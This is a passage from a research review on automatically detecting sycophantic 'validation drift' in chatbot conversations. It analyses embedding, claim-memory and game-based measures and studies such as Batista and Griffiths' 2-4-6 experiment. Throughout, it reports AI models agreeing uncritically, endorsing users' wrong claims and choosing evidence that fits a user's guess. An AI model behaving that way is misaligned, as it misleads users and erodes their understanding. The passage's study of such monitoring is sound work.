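A reply's gain can never be negative, so a false statement that is new and relevant counts as progress. This is because the software treats each sentence as a measurement but records only its direction (what someone measured), not its reading (the result). In a Gaussian model with fixed noise, the uncertainty that remains after a measurement doesn't depend on the reading, so "The gutter is blocked" and "The gutter is clear" would narrow the distribution by similar amounts.

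Some statistical models become less certain when new evidence conflicts with old, because they estimate the noise as they go. He and colleagues held the noise constant to get a fast measure that never falls. As a result, a good correction can't register as a rise in uncertainty.

Corrections may even look like repetition, because embedding models handle negation badly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that they give high cosine similarity to pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a negated version, and found that most general-purpose models did not place the paraphrase clearly closer. If the assistant retracts an earlier claim and the retraction has a similarity of 0.9 to the original, it would score 0.23 nats in the worked example, compared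 with 0.35 for a new point. The lower score could help trigger the alarm even if the retraction is the most valuable reply in the conversation.

As these limits suggest, the measure agreed less well with UltraFeedback's ratings for truthfulness and honesty than with its ratings for helpfulness. In another experiment, which seems to suggest the opposite, He and colleagues paired true statements, such as one naming Berlin as the capital of Germany, with copies that named the wrong city. With mild relevance weighting, the default embedding model scored the true version higher about 66 per cent of the time. Stricter weighting raised this to as much as 93 per cent, and a larger model from the same family almost always scored the true version higher under many settings.

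The embedding model's relevance weights probably don't measure factual accuracy. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight models that use embeddings to match passages to questions, including two from the family that He and colleagues used. The more strongly a model associated an answer with a question, the more it favoured passages containing that answer. This held even when the passage with that answer described the wrong relationship and the competing passage described the right one. A sentence about Berlin may therefore get a higher relevance weight just because the model associates Berlin with questions about Germany's capital.

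Such associations help with capital cities but not with a gutter that nobody has inspected. They could do harm if the model associates damp walls mainly with rising damp, because the common explanation would look more relevant than the true one.

### Echoes count as new

The most serious problem for detecting validation drift is that the algorithm's running record, the precision matrix, contains nothing the user has said. The software adds only the assistant's sentences to the matrix and uses the user's message only to set the relevance weights.

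Suppose the homeowner writes, "So it's definitely rising damp," and the assistant, which has not yet said so itself, answers, "Yes, it's definitely rising damp." The reply is almost identical to her message, so it gets nearly the highest possible relevance weight, and it is also new to the record. If its similarity to her message is 0.95, it scores 0.78 nats under the default settings. A useful objection, such as "An overflowing gutter would soak that wall too," might have a similarity of 0.5 and score 0.55 nats. By the chain rule, the echo should score zero because her message already contains everything in it, but the estimator omits the step that would ensure this.

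Stricter relevance weighting makes the problem worse. He and colleagues got their best results on false statements by raising the similarity to a power between 3 and 6. With a power of 4, the echo would still score 0.72 nats, but the objection about the gutter would score only 0.11. A setting that seems better at separating true from false statements about capital cities would therefore penalise the assistant for raising the objection.

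The similarities in this example are invented, but research on search systems has found the same bias towards matching words. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested embedding models older than the default in He and colleagues' experiments. Documents scored higher when they repeated the names in a question or matched its exact wording. For a question about who published a video game, one misleading document contained the game's title three times but not the publisher's name. When Fayyaz and colleagues combined several such features, even the best models selected the document containing the answer less than 10 per cent of the time.

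The software also measures relevance against the user's latest message rather than her original question. When she asks a question, a reply's closeness to her message is a reasonable sign that it addresses the question, but once she starts stating conclusions, replies that resemble those conclusions score higher.

The discount for repetition offers only limited protection. The same echo scores 0.29 nats if the assistant repeats it a turn later, so an assistant that kept restating one diagnosis would eventually show a low gain. But a user in validation drift may offer a new opinion each time. The homeowner could say that her neighbour was right, then that a chemical barrier is the only lasting cure, then that a survey would be a waste of money. If the assistant restated each opinion, every echo would be new to the record and highly relevant to her latest message. Her conversation would keep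 scoring high unless the software added her sentences to the record before scoring each reply.

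## Counting new claims with a running memory

Software can also record a conversation as a list of claims in plain words and check each new claim against the list. In *CIG*, Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026) do this to measure Conversational Information Gain, which is how much an utterance advances a group's shared understanding of a topic, given what the group already knows. They presented the work in July 2026 at ACL, a major computational linguistics conference. They designed the method for public debates and community meetings, but an alarm could use it to check whether a chatbot's reply adds anything to its earlier ones.

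### Add, update or ignore

A language model, GPT-5-mini, first breaks each utterance into claims, short statements that make sense on their own and can each be true or false. It uses the surrounding conversation to replace words such as "it" and "they" with what they refer to. In one example, a sentence about gun ownership yields five claims: that a gun raises the risk of suicide, misuse, theft and use in a domestic quarrel, and that owning one is too risky.

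An embedding model then finds the stored claims most similar to each new one, and GPT-5-mini judges whether either claim entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true as well. Suppose the memory holds the assistant's earlier claim to the homeowner that the damp is coming from outside the house. The table shows what would happen with three possible next replies.

| Next reply | Relation to the stored claim | Action |
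|---|---|---|
| "As I said, the damp is coming from outside." | Each entails the other | Ignore |
| "The damp is coming from the gutter." | The new claim entails the stored one | Update the stored claim with the detail |
| "Rising damp seldom climbs above a metre." | No entailment or contradiction | Add |

The software also ignores a claim that is vaguer than one already in its memory. If the assistant names the gutter and later says only that the water comes from outside, the memory stays the same.

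A contradiction also triggers an update, and the new claim replaces the old one. If the assistant decided that an indoor pipe was causing the damp after all, the retraction would count as one change, just as a new fact would. A statement and its denial have similar embeddings. This is a drawback for the measure of He and colleagues, but here it helps the software find the old claim, and the entailment check can then identify the conflict.

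A reply's score is the number of claims it adds or updates. The software doesn't check whether claims are true, so replacing a correct diagnosis with a wrong one counts as an update. Like the measures based on bits and embeddings, the count undervalues short, decisive answers. A list of eight possible causes can score 8, while "It's the gutter" scores 1.

The method is also slow. Updating the memory took an average of 7.65 seconds per utterance, compared with about a fifth of a second to score a reply with embeddings. An operator could still run it in the background, or only on conversations that a faster measure has flagged.

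### The rating scale

Chen and colleagues used human ratings to test whether memory changes match people's impressions. Their scale has four levels for overall gain and for each of three aspects: novelty, relevance and implication scope. Implication scope is how far a statement's implications reach beyond the speaker and the case at hand.

| Level | Overall gain | Novelty | Relevance | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
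| 1 | Repeats or obstructs | Repetition | Off topic | This moment only, such as whose turn it is |
| 2 | Small clarification | Minor or predictable detail | Indirect link | One case, fact or opinion |
| 3 | New detail within existing ideas | New evidence or example | Related but not central | Generalises from a case to a wider group |
| 4 | New idea or new way of framing the topic | New principle or line of reasoning | Directly on topic | General principle |

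The researchers illustrate overall gain with invented remarks by a police chief in a debate on whether guns reduce crime. Saying only that the other side is wrong scores 1. Suggesting that some attackers may back off from armed officers scores 3, because it adds a mechanism to an argument already under way. The chief scores 4 by pointing out that arming police may deter some assaults but make other encounters deadlier, so the answer depends on which outcomes one counts. Giving flat disagreement the lowest score is helpful because an alarm should measure new content without rewarding an assistant just for being contrary.

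### What the raters and GPT-5 did

The study used ten televised debates from the series Intelligence Squared and ten community discussions about the future of Durham. Chen and colleagues selected four segments from each, 80 in total, and recruited 88 people to rate them, later dropping 10. The raters saw the topic, a summary of the earlier discussion and the three preceding utterances. They did not rate moderators' turns or very short utterances, so a three-word answer like "It's the gutter" would not have received a rating.

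Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.589 on overall gain for the debates and 0.567 for the community discussions. Agreement on the separate aspects ranged from 0.506 to 0.669. These figures are respectable for such a subjective task, but the quality control raised them. When the first two raters of a session agreed poorly, the researchers hired a third and removed the outlier.

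GPT-5 then rated the same utterances, given the same background information. The table shows how far its ratings of overall gain were from the average human rating, in points on the four-level scale, with a typical annotator's error for comparison.

| | GPT-5 | Typical annotator |
|---|---|---|
| TV debates | 0.457 | 0.656 |
| Community discussions | 0.520 | 0.631 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans. Each person's error is measured against the average rating of the other people who rated the same segment, which is just one person's rating when there are two raters. GPT-5's error is measured against the average of both, which is steadier. If people's errors are independent and similar in size, an equally skilled third person measured against that steadier average would have an error about 13 per cent lower, or roughly 0.57 and 0.55. GPT-5's error is still lower, though only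 just in the community discussions. The researchers also favoured segments where the summary of earlier discussion had improved GPT-5's scoring, which probably makes the model look better than it is.

Still, the result suggests that an operator could have a language model rate replies directly, without counting claims. But the result is based on an audience's impressions of a public discussion, and a homeowner with a damp wall might find different remarks informative.

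### How much the memory adds to length

Chen and colleagues correlated people's ratings of overall gain with the memory counts and with several simpler measures. One, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight the more often it appears in an utterance and the fewer other utterances contain it. Another, mean word specificity, is the average rarity of an utterance's words within the discussion.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
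|---|---|
| Memory changes, relevant utterances only | 0.726 |
| All memory changes | 0.720 |
| Number of claims extracted | 0.713 |
| TF-IDF sum | 0.701 |
| Length in tokens | 0.697 |
| Surprisal sum | 0.678 |
| Number of words new to the discussion | 0.601 |
| Mean word specificity | 0.223 |

Most of the measures near the top are totals, which grow with utterance length, and the only average is at the bottom. Even the surprisal sum did slightly worse than counting tokens. Maës and colleagues found no correlation between average surprisal and experts' labels, so the sum's success may be mostly due to length.

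The squares of these correlations give the share of the variation in ratings that each measure accounts for. Length accounts for 49 per cent, counting claims without a memory for 51 per cent, and the best memory measure for 53 per cent. Comparing the claims with the memory adds about one percentage point, and the relevance filter adds about one more. That filter counts changes only in utterances that GPT-5 rated above 2 for relevance, so its contribution comes from GPT-5's judgement and not from the memory. The researchers don't give margins of error for the correlations, and with differences this small, the order of the top few measures could be due to chance.

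They acknowledge that the raters had read summaries generated from the memory, which might favour the memory counts. When they instead used GPT-5's ratings based on the full transcript, the correlation was again 0.720 for all memory changes and 0.687 for length.

Chen and colleagues tried to predict overall gain from word count alone, then added people's ratings of novelty and relevance. Adding the ratings lowered AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra predictors and is lower for better models, from 473 to 416 for the debates and from 643 to 565 for the community discussions. Novelty and relevance therefore matter beyond length, but the automatic counts account for little of that improvement.

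The link with length also appears outside debates. *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature* (2015) found that people rated longer sentences as more informative. But length may be a less reliable sign of information in a chatbot's replies, because a chatbot with nothing to add can still write 200 words of agreement when a debater might stop talking. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) simulated 18,000 conversations between two language models, one playing a cook and the other an assistant. Cooks who asked engaged questions got replies up to 90 per cent longer than cooks who were as brief as possible, but with only 38 per cent more pieces of information. If both figures describe the same replies, the longer ones had about 27 per cent less information per word.

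If the speakers seldom repeated themselves, that would also explain the memory's small advantage, because nearly every claim would be an addition and counting changes would be almost the same as counting claims. In a stalled chatbot conversation, the assistant might reword six of its earlier claims at the same length as before. The claim count would still be six, but the number of memory changes would be zero. The study therefore doesn't test the memory on stalled conversations, where an alarm would need it most.

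New wording is a poor indicator of new content, although counting new words would take less computation than counting new claims. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a study of creative writing, expert writers judged that about 91 per cent of the expressions with the most unusual word sequences were not creative.

### Errors in the memory

The count depends on how finely the software divides an utterance. The sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" can count as one claim or as three. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method extracted an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another 32.9. As with the scoring model for surprisal, an operator would have to use the same extraction method throughout.

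Missed claims are a more serious problem. If the software fails to store a claim, a later repetition looks new, and a stalled conversation seems productive. Chen, Lau and Frermann built their memory on Mem0, a system that helps AI agents remember users. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested Mem0 on long simulated chats between users and an assistant. It stored 42.9 per cent of the facts it should have. It made 25.5 per cent of the necessary updates correctly and missed 74 per cent. When the researchers added irrelevant dialogue to the chats, the share of facts stored fell to 3.2 per cent.

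Several of the people who ran that test also worked on MemOS, the rival system that scored best, so the comparison deserves some caution. Mem0 is also designed to select facts about a user, while the version for debates tries to extract every substantial claim. The debate version may miss fewer claims, but developers of an alarm would need to measure how many it misses in chatbot replies before trusting a drop in the count, or the lack of one.

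Even a perfect memory wouldn't show whether the user still needs anything, because it lists only what someone has already said. *Useless but Safe?* could measure what was missing because it used a prepared checklist for every question, with 18 items on average.

### The weakest aspect

A simple count also scores a reply with ten trivial claims higher than one with two good ones. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 rate each claim for novelty, relevance and scope, then tried different ways of combining the scores to predict people's overall ratings. Averaging the two highest claim scores in an utterance worked best for each aspect. Taking the lowest of the three aspect scores then worked much better than averaging all three. The best combination had an average error of 0.583 points.

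The researchers conclude that an utterance seems only as informative as its weakest aspect. Suppose the assistant's remark about salt in Venetian palaces scores 4 for novelty, 1 for relevance and 3 for scope. The homeowner's opinion of the remark would be closer to the lowest score, 1, than to the average, 2.7.

Part of this result could arise simply because overall gain scores tend to be lower than the aspect scores. In a pilot discussion that one of the researchers rated, the average scores were 3.0 for relevance, 2.3 for scope and 2.0 for novelty, but 1.9 for overall gain. The mean of the three aspects is about 2.4, so using it to predict overall gain would usually give too high a score. Using the lowest aspect score brings the prediction down, whether or not people actually judge utterances by their weakest aspect.

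Scope should probably be left out when applying the method to private conversations. Even for public debates, adding it to novelty and relevance hardly changed how well the models fit overall gain. "Your gutter is blocked" concerns one house, so it scores 2 for scope however much it helps the homeowner. If the lowest aspect set the overall score, that reply could not score above 2, while scope would not limit the score of a platitude about the importance of dry homes.

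### After a challenge

The researchers also used the ratings to study what happens after a moderator intervenes. They sorted moderators' turns using the scheme from *WHoW* (Chen, Frermann and Lau, 2024), in which "confronting" means prompting one speaker to respond to another's statement, question or opinion. In the TV debates, information gain peaked after confronting turns, typically in the next contribution. Moderators of the community discussions didn't confront anyone, and gains there tended to come several turns after an intervention.

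This doesn't prove that confrontation produces new information. A moderator may step in just when someone has a substantial point to answer, and a challenged debater may simply talk for longer, which tends to raise ratings. But the result suggests trying to revive a stalled chatbot by asking it to answer the best case against the user's view.

### Other speakers and lost doubts

Two choices that make sense for debates cause problems in a chatbot conversation. The first is that the software compares a claim only with the same speaker's earlier claims. This preserves disagreements, because one debater's claim can't overwrite another's, but when an assistant repeats a user's claim, the software stores it as new. The human raters, though, saw a summary of what everyone had said and were told to give repetition a low score. For a conversation between two parties, developers could compare each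 reply with both speakers' earlier claims.

The second choice is to remove hedges. The software turns "I feel that maybe the transport cost is too high" into "The transport cost is too high", because Chen, Lau and Frermann found that this makes the entailment checks more reliable. Suppose the assistant has told the homeowner that she has rising damp, and then says, "It may be rising damp, but I'm less sure than I was." Without the hedges, the new claim is the same as the old one, so the software may miss a useful correction.

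If the assistant instead said "Maybe it isn't rising damp", removing the hedge would leave a flat denial. The denial contradicts the stored claim, so it would count as a full change, and the memory would record a firmer retraction than the assistant made. Whether doubt counts as a change would therefore depend on how the assistant phrased it.

Reducing sentences to claims also removes hedges, so the software loses the evidence that an assistant has become more certain for no reason. If the assistant says "It might be rising damp" and three turns later "It's definitely rising damp", both sentences reduce to the same claim, and the software correctly finds no new content in the second.

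*CREDENCE* (2026) also splits text into single claims, but its instructions require the model to keep expressions of possibility and reporting verbs. Its automatic check relies on a list of reporting verbs such as "claimed" and "suggested", so it could miss a dropped "maybe". An extractor for the alarm would need to keep such words, and its developers would have to test how well a language model judges entailment between "It may be rising damp" and "It is rising damp".

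## Games that measured density, agreement and success together

Votes and ratings show which conversations people like, but not whether anyone in them reached the right answer. In *MT-PINGEVAL*, which Google DeepMind released in February 2026, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues had pairs of language models play games with answers that software can check, then measured how dense the players' messages were and how readily the players agreed with each other.

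In each game, both players hold information that the other can't see, and they win or lose together.

| Game | What the players see | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | One board each, from the same game | Decide which board came earlier |
| Two pictures | One picture each, and a question about both | Answer true or false |
| Photographs | One for the describer, six for the guesser | Find the describer's photograph, or report no match |
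| Shapes | One for the describer, four for the guesser | Find the describer's shape, or report no match |
| Names | A table of people each | Find the one person in both tables |

In one photograph game, GPT-4o played both the describer and the guesser. The describer reported a bird with a yellow head and a black body among reeds near water. The guesser asked about its pose and surroundings, learned it was facing left and gripping the reeds, and correctly chose the fifth photograph.

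Each pair could exchange up to 256 tokens, split equally over 2, 4, 8 or 16 messages. With 2 messages, each player sent one of up to 128 tokens, and with 16, each sent eight of up to 16 tokens. More messages should never hurt, because the players could cut a long message into pieces and send them in order. They should help if the players use the extra turns to ask about what matters.

In the photograph and shape games, every model did worse when allowed more messages, mainly because the players stopped too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than 4 of its 16 messages on average in the photograph game. Scores in the name game rose with more messages, but at 16 messages a simple program that proposed people at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on. Much stronger models have since replaced all five that the researchers tested, so the failure rates are probably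 out of date. Those rates matter less for an alarm than how density and agreement related to success.

### Dense messages that didn't help

The density measure has two parts:

density = 100 × (content words ÷ all words) × novelty

Content words are those left after removing function words such as "the" and fillers such as "okay". Novelty uses TF-IDF, the word weighting that Chen, Lau and Frermann compared with their memory counts. A word's weight in a message is the number of times it appears there, multiplied by ln(n/d), where n is the number of messages in the conversation and d is the number that contain the word. The software averages the nonzero weights within each message, then averages the results over all the messages.

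In a conversation of four messages, a word that appears once has a weight of ln 4, or 1.39. A word that appears in two messages has a weight of 0.69 in each, and one that appears in all four has a weight of zero. If the homeowner and the assistant both mention her gutter in every message, the word "gutter" has no weight, even if they are learning a lot about it. An irrelevant word used once, such as "otters", would have the full weight of 1.39. Eisenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the formula favours players who stop early or keep changing the subject over players who develop one line of reasoning.

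The formula also gives a word the same weight whether someone is introducing or repeating it, because d covers the whole conversation. A useful early message therefore counts as less novel if a later one refers back to it. A live monitor would have to compare each message only with earlier ones.

Density did not correlate with success and had no consistent relationship with the number of messages. In chess, Gemma3-12B wrote the densest messages, with phrases such as "strong central pawn structure", but its answers were no better than chance. Counting the pieces works much better, because captures can only reduce the number on the board. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro found that strategy, and stating a piece count takes very few words.

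These results are good evidence that a dense conversation isn't necessarily useful. They are weaker evidence about an alarm that detects a drop, because the researchers compared whole conversations rather than successive replies. The most common failure in the photograph and shape games was also that players gave up while they still had plenty to ask, which is the opposite of a stalled conversation.

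### People who said little and succeeded

The photograph game comes from an earlier study, *MD3* (Eisenstein, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), which recorded pairs of English speakers playing it over voice calls. The guessers chose the right photograph 90.6 per cent of the time in India, 86.1 per cent in Nigeria and 91.3 per cent in the United States. By the formula above, the pairs' conversations averaged a density of about 25, compared with 40 to 70 for the models. Each pair needed only about 60 words per photograph, and 89 per cent of the conversations contained a filler or an acknowledgement such as "um" or "okay".

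One pair was discussing a grey dog with a chain round its neck. The guesser asked whether the dog was looking left, heard the answer and finished with "Okay, okay. Done." That message has no content words, so its novelty is zero and it lowers the conversation's average. But the describer learned from it that the guesser had made a choice and they could move on.

*MT-PINGEVAL* acknowledges that the comparison with the models is rough. People had to choose among twelve photographs instead of six, which made their task harder, but they never had to consider that none might match. They had no limit on words or messages, and the organisers encouraged them to solve as many games as they could in five minutes. They were also speaking, and speech is full of fillers, so much of the gap in density may be a difference between speech and writing. Even so, the human games show that people can do very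 well with low-density talk.

Coherence may be part of the reason. Eisenstein and colleagues scored coherence from 0 to 3, based on how far successive messages stayed on the same thing. People averaged 0.86 in the photograph game, higher than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro without reasoning. Messages that stay on the same thing usually name it again, which lowers density. Coherence isn't a reliable sign of success either, because in other games the models often scored well by exchanging formulaic questions and answers.

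People can also use fewer words without losing accuracy in typed conversations. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had one partner describe twelve pictures of baskets so that the other could put them in order, then repeat the task with the same baskets for a total of four rounds. The 32 human pairs gained about 4 percentage points of accuracy a round and used about 75 fewer words each time, as they settled on short names for the baskets. Pairs of GPT-5.2 players lost about 5 points a round and did not use significantly fewer words.

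Shorter descriptions did not guarantee success. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, the descriptions shrank by about 37 words a round, almost exactly as fast as in the human pairs, but accuracy fell by 15 points a round. The human pairs reused about the same share of words from one round to the next, while in the mixed pairs that share fell. There were only 17 mixed pairs, but a measure that rewards new wording would have scored them above the successful human pairs.

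An operator can also change how much a model writes. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) found that models shorten repeated descriptions when forcefully instructed to use few words, but not when asked to be concise yet informative. Changing the instructions could therefore trigger or suppress an alarm without affecting how well the assistant was doing.

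### Agreeing politely and giving way

The chess games included two tests of sycophancy, both limited to 8 messages. One examined what happened when a player proposed an answer without formally entering it. The researchers found these proposals by searching for phrases such as "my board came first". Only the Gemini 2.5 models with reasoning made such proposals often, in 42.9 per cent of games for Flash and 21.4 per cent for Pro.

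The players accepted correct proposals at a much higher rate than wrong ones, but they may still have accepted many wrong ones. Accepted proposals were right 90.0 per cent of the time for Flash and 95.0 per cent for Pro, compared with 83.4 and 91.4 per cent for the models' answers overall. If Flash's proposals were right as often as its final answers, its players accepted correct proposals at about 1.8 times the rate of wrong ones. At that ratio, if they accepted nine in ten of the correct proposals, they also accepted half of the wrong ones.

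The other test used Gemini Pro to judge whether each conversation contained uncritical agreement, contained support for a false or unsupported claim, or was free of sycophancy. It found sycophancy in 16 to 20 per cent of games, with no significant differences between models and no clear link to success. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning also apologised in 19.6 per cent of games. In one game between Gemini 2.5 Flash players, one player apologised for misstating a bishop's position and then gave the same square again.

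The researchers call what the judge measured "stylistic" sycophancy, but the type it found most often was support for a false or unsupported claim, which concerns substance. The judge was given the conversation but not the boards, so it could notice contradictions but could not check who was right. Its instructions also defined repeating the other player's statements without adding information as sycophancy. An alarm with such a judge would penalise the same repetition twice, as a lack of new content and as agreement.

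In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) separated tone from substance more cleanly. They took online forum comments telling someone they were in the wrong and had a language model rewrite them to engage more thoughtfully with that person's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher on four common signs of sycophancy: validation, indirectness, positivity and acceptance of the user's framing. In an experiment, 200 participants rated rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale.

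An agreement detector based on those signs could flag a tactful correction as agreement. If the assistant told the homeowner, "I can see why your neighbour's wall worries you, but this patch is too high for rising damp," it would validate her concern but reject her diagnosis.

Isley and colleagues measured giving way by describing the same dispute once from the user's point of view and once in the neutral third person, then comparing the verdicts. A score of 0.5 means the point of view made no difference overall, and a higher score means the model favoured the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50, although they differed considerably in tone. A live monitor couldn't calculate this score from the transcript alone, because the model has to be asked again without the user's slant.

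Tone still provides some evidence about substance. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 when the researchers told it to be more receptive, but was 0.48 when they had it reach a judgement first and then revise the wording. Training can have a similar effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and found that their error rate rose by about 7 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Training three of the models to sound cold did not cause a similar rise. An alarm could therefore treat growing warmth as a reason to check whether the assistant has dropped a justified objection, but not as proof that it has.

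The distinction also exists inside models. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found separate patterns of internal activity for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. Strengthening or weakening one of them left the others almost unchanged. An operator with access to a model's internals might therefore be able to tell sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement even when the two look identical in a transcript. But the main tests used sums and simple facts that the model demonstrably knew, so the results may not apply to facts an assistant doesn't know, such as the state of the homeowner's gutter.

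### What a game partner doesn't want

Both players in these games lose if they endorse a wrong answer. A user, however, may want to hear that she is right, and nothing in the conversation penalises the assistant for telling her so. The assistant may even benefit. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than other people did, and that people trusted sycophantic models more.

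Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave models a rival answer either as a user's follow-up or side by side with the model's own answer. The models endorsed the rival answer more often when it came from a user. Casual remarks such as "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" swayed them more readily than formal critiques did, even when the remarks gave little or no justification. The chess players' selectiveness may therefore overstate how well the same models would resist a homeowner who is fairly sure she has rising damp.

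In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive it. Two models playing chess can't show whether a user would find agreement reassuring, patronising or persuasive. Their games also end within 16 short messages, while validation drift may take much longer to develop. Studying it therefore requires records of real users' conversations.

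## New replies that teach the user nothing

A reply can be new, relevant and true and still bring the user no closer to the truth, because the value of a fact depends on how the assistant chose it. Suppose the homeowner's wall has a faint tide mark, which suggests rising damp, and a patch that grows after rain, which suggests the gutter. If the assistant mentions only the tide mark, it tells her something new and true. But if she takes it as a fair sample of the evidence, she will become more confident that rising damp is the cause, and another fact chosen the same way will add to that confidence. A measure of new content can't detect this because it scores only what the reply contains, which doesn't show what the assistant left out.

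Two papers from February 2026 work out what happens to a user who reasons perfectly about what she hears but doesn't know how the chatbot selects it.

### Why the average belief doesn't move

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) treat sycophancy as a sampling problem. The user has initial evidence, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h*, picked at random in proportion to those probabilities. For example, if she is 60 per cent sure of rising damp, she names it 60 per cent of the time.

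An unbiased chatbot would ignore h* and reply with an example, d₁, drawn from the way the world really is. After enough examples she would settle on the true hypothesis, provided she had considered it. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws the example as if h* were true. She doesn't know this, so she applies Bayes' rule as usual:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) ÷ Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

To find the average belief after the reply, we weight each possible result by how often the chatbot produces that example. It produces d₁ with probability Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀), which is the same sum as the denominator above, so the two cancel:

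average belief in h = Σ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

The last step sums over all possible examples, and their probabilities under h add up to 1. So the average belief after the reply equals the belief before it, whichever hypothesis is true.

Suppose the homeowner thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that rising damp is the cause and a 40 per cent chance that the gutter is. Each fact supports one cause or the other, and it supports the real cause 60 per cent of the time. A chatbot that draws facts to fit her stated guess will produce one for rising damp 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). That fact raises her belief in rising damp to 69.2 per cent, while a fact for the gutter lowers it to 50 per cent. Her average belief therefore stays at 60 per cent (0.52 × 69.2 + 0.48 × 50). If the gutter is to blame, an unbiased chatbot's first fact would lower the average to 57.7 per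 cent, and later facts would keep lowering it.

As the replies accumulate, however, each user's belief concentrates on one hypothesis. Out of 100 homeowners who start at 60 per cent, about 60 will end up certain of rising damp and 40 certain of the gutter. The average belief in rising damp is still 60 per cent, but each homeowner has lost all 0.97 bits of her initial uncertainty. The 40 who blame the gutter are right, but just as many would have blamed it if it had been sound.

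The result depends on the user naming hypotheses in proportion to her belief. If she always names the one she thinks more likely, her average belief in it rises, from 60 to 61.5 per cent after one fact in this example. A user who initially favours the wrong hypothesis would then become less accurate on average.

### Guessing a rule about numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They told 557 participants that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by talking to a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their guess from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 100 (certainly correct). The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people in such tasks tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by 2".

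| Chatbot's instructions | Possible next sequence after that guess | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Show random even numbers | 40-6-22 | 29.5% |
| Break the participant's guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant, with no instruction about sequences | The chatbot's choice | 11.8% |
| Fit the participant's guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| None beyond running the task (default) | The chatbot's choice | 5.9% |

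The difference between random sequences and the default chatbot is large, at 23.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). The evidence for the other differences is weaker. Sequences that broke the guess did not lead to significantly more discoveries than sequences that fitted it, and they beat the default chatbot only narrowly, on a one-sided test. One likely reason is that 2-8-14 rules out "going up by 2" but not "rising even numbers" or "equal steps", whereas 40-6-22 rules out all three.

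Confidence followed almost the opposite pattern to discovery. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 9.5 points among participants shown sequences that fit their guess and by 5.4 among those using the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points when the sequences contradicted the guess and by 56.8 when they were random. Participants rated their current guess, so the large drop partly reflects people abandoning a bad first idea without yet trusting the next one. An alarm that used rising confidence as a measure of learning would have ranked the two chatbots whose users learned least above the others.

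Uneven dropout complicates the comparison. In the random condition, 16.1 per cent of participants gave no final rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the fitting condition. If those who left were struggling, the discovery rate of 29.5 per cent is too high. But even if the same share gave no final guess and none of them would have found the rule, the rate would still be about 25 per cent, four times that of the default chatbot. Operators who judge an assistant by whether users stay could also be misled, since people were most likely to leave the condition in which they learned the most.

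Most measures of new content would rate the fitting sequences as productive. A chatbot could offer 8-10-12, then 14-16-18, then 20-22-24, without repeating a number. Each statement that a sequence obeys the rule is true and relevant, and none entails or contradicts another, so a running memory of claims would gain an entry each time. But all three sequences fit both "even numbers going up by 2" and "even numbers", so the user can't tell from them which rule is right.

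Counting bits would work somewhat better. If the chatbot picks from the 64 even numbers up to 128, three random ones carry 18 bits. Once a scoring model is given the participant's guess, only the first number of a sequence that fits the guess is hard to predict, so the sequence carries about 6 bits. The score would be low, but it would be about as low in the first round as in the last, so an alarm triggered by a drop in the score would not go off.

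The same sequences can make a careful reasoner very confident in the wrong rule. Among even numbers up to 100, 48 three-number sequences go up by 2, while 125,000 are possible in total if numbers can repeat. Someone who believes the chatbot draws at random from everything the rule allows should consider 8-10-12 about 2,600 times more likely under the narrow rule than under the true one. Her arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot did not choose its example that way.

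The task was abstract and took a median of 5.4 minutes, and participants had little at stake. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that people may respond differently when the subject is a deeply held belief, and that matching the user's idea is often right in creative work. A major strength of the task is that it has a known right answer, which would also make it useful for testing an alarm.

### A hundred rounds with a selective chatbot

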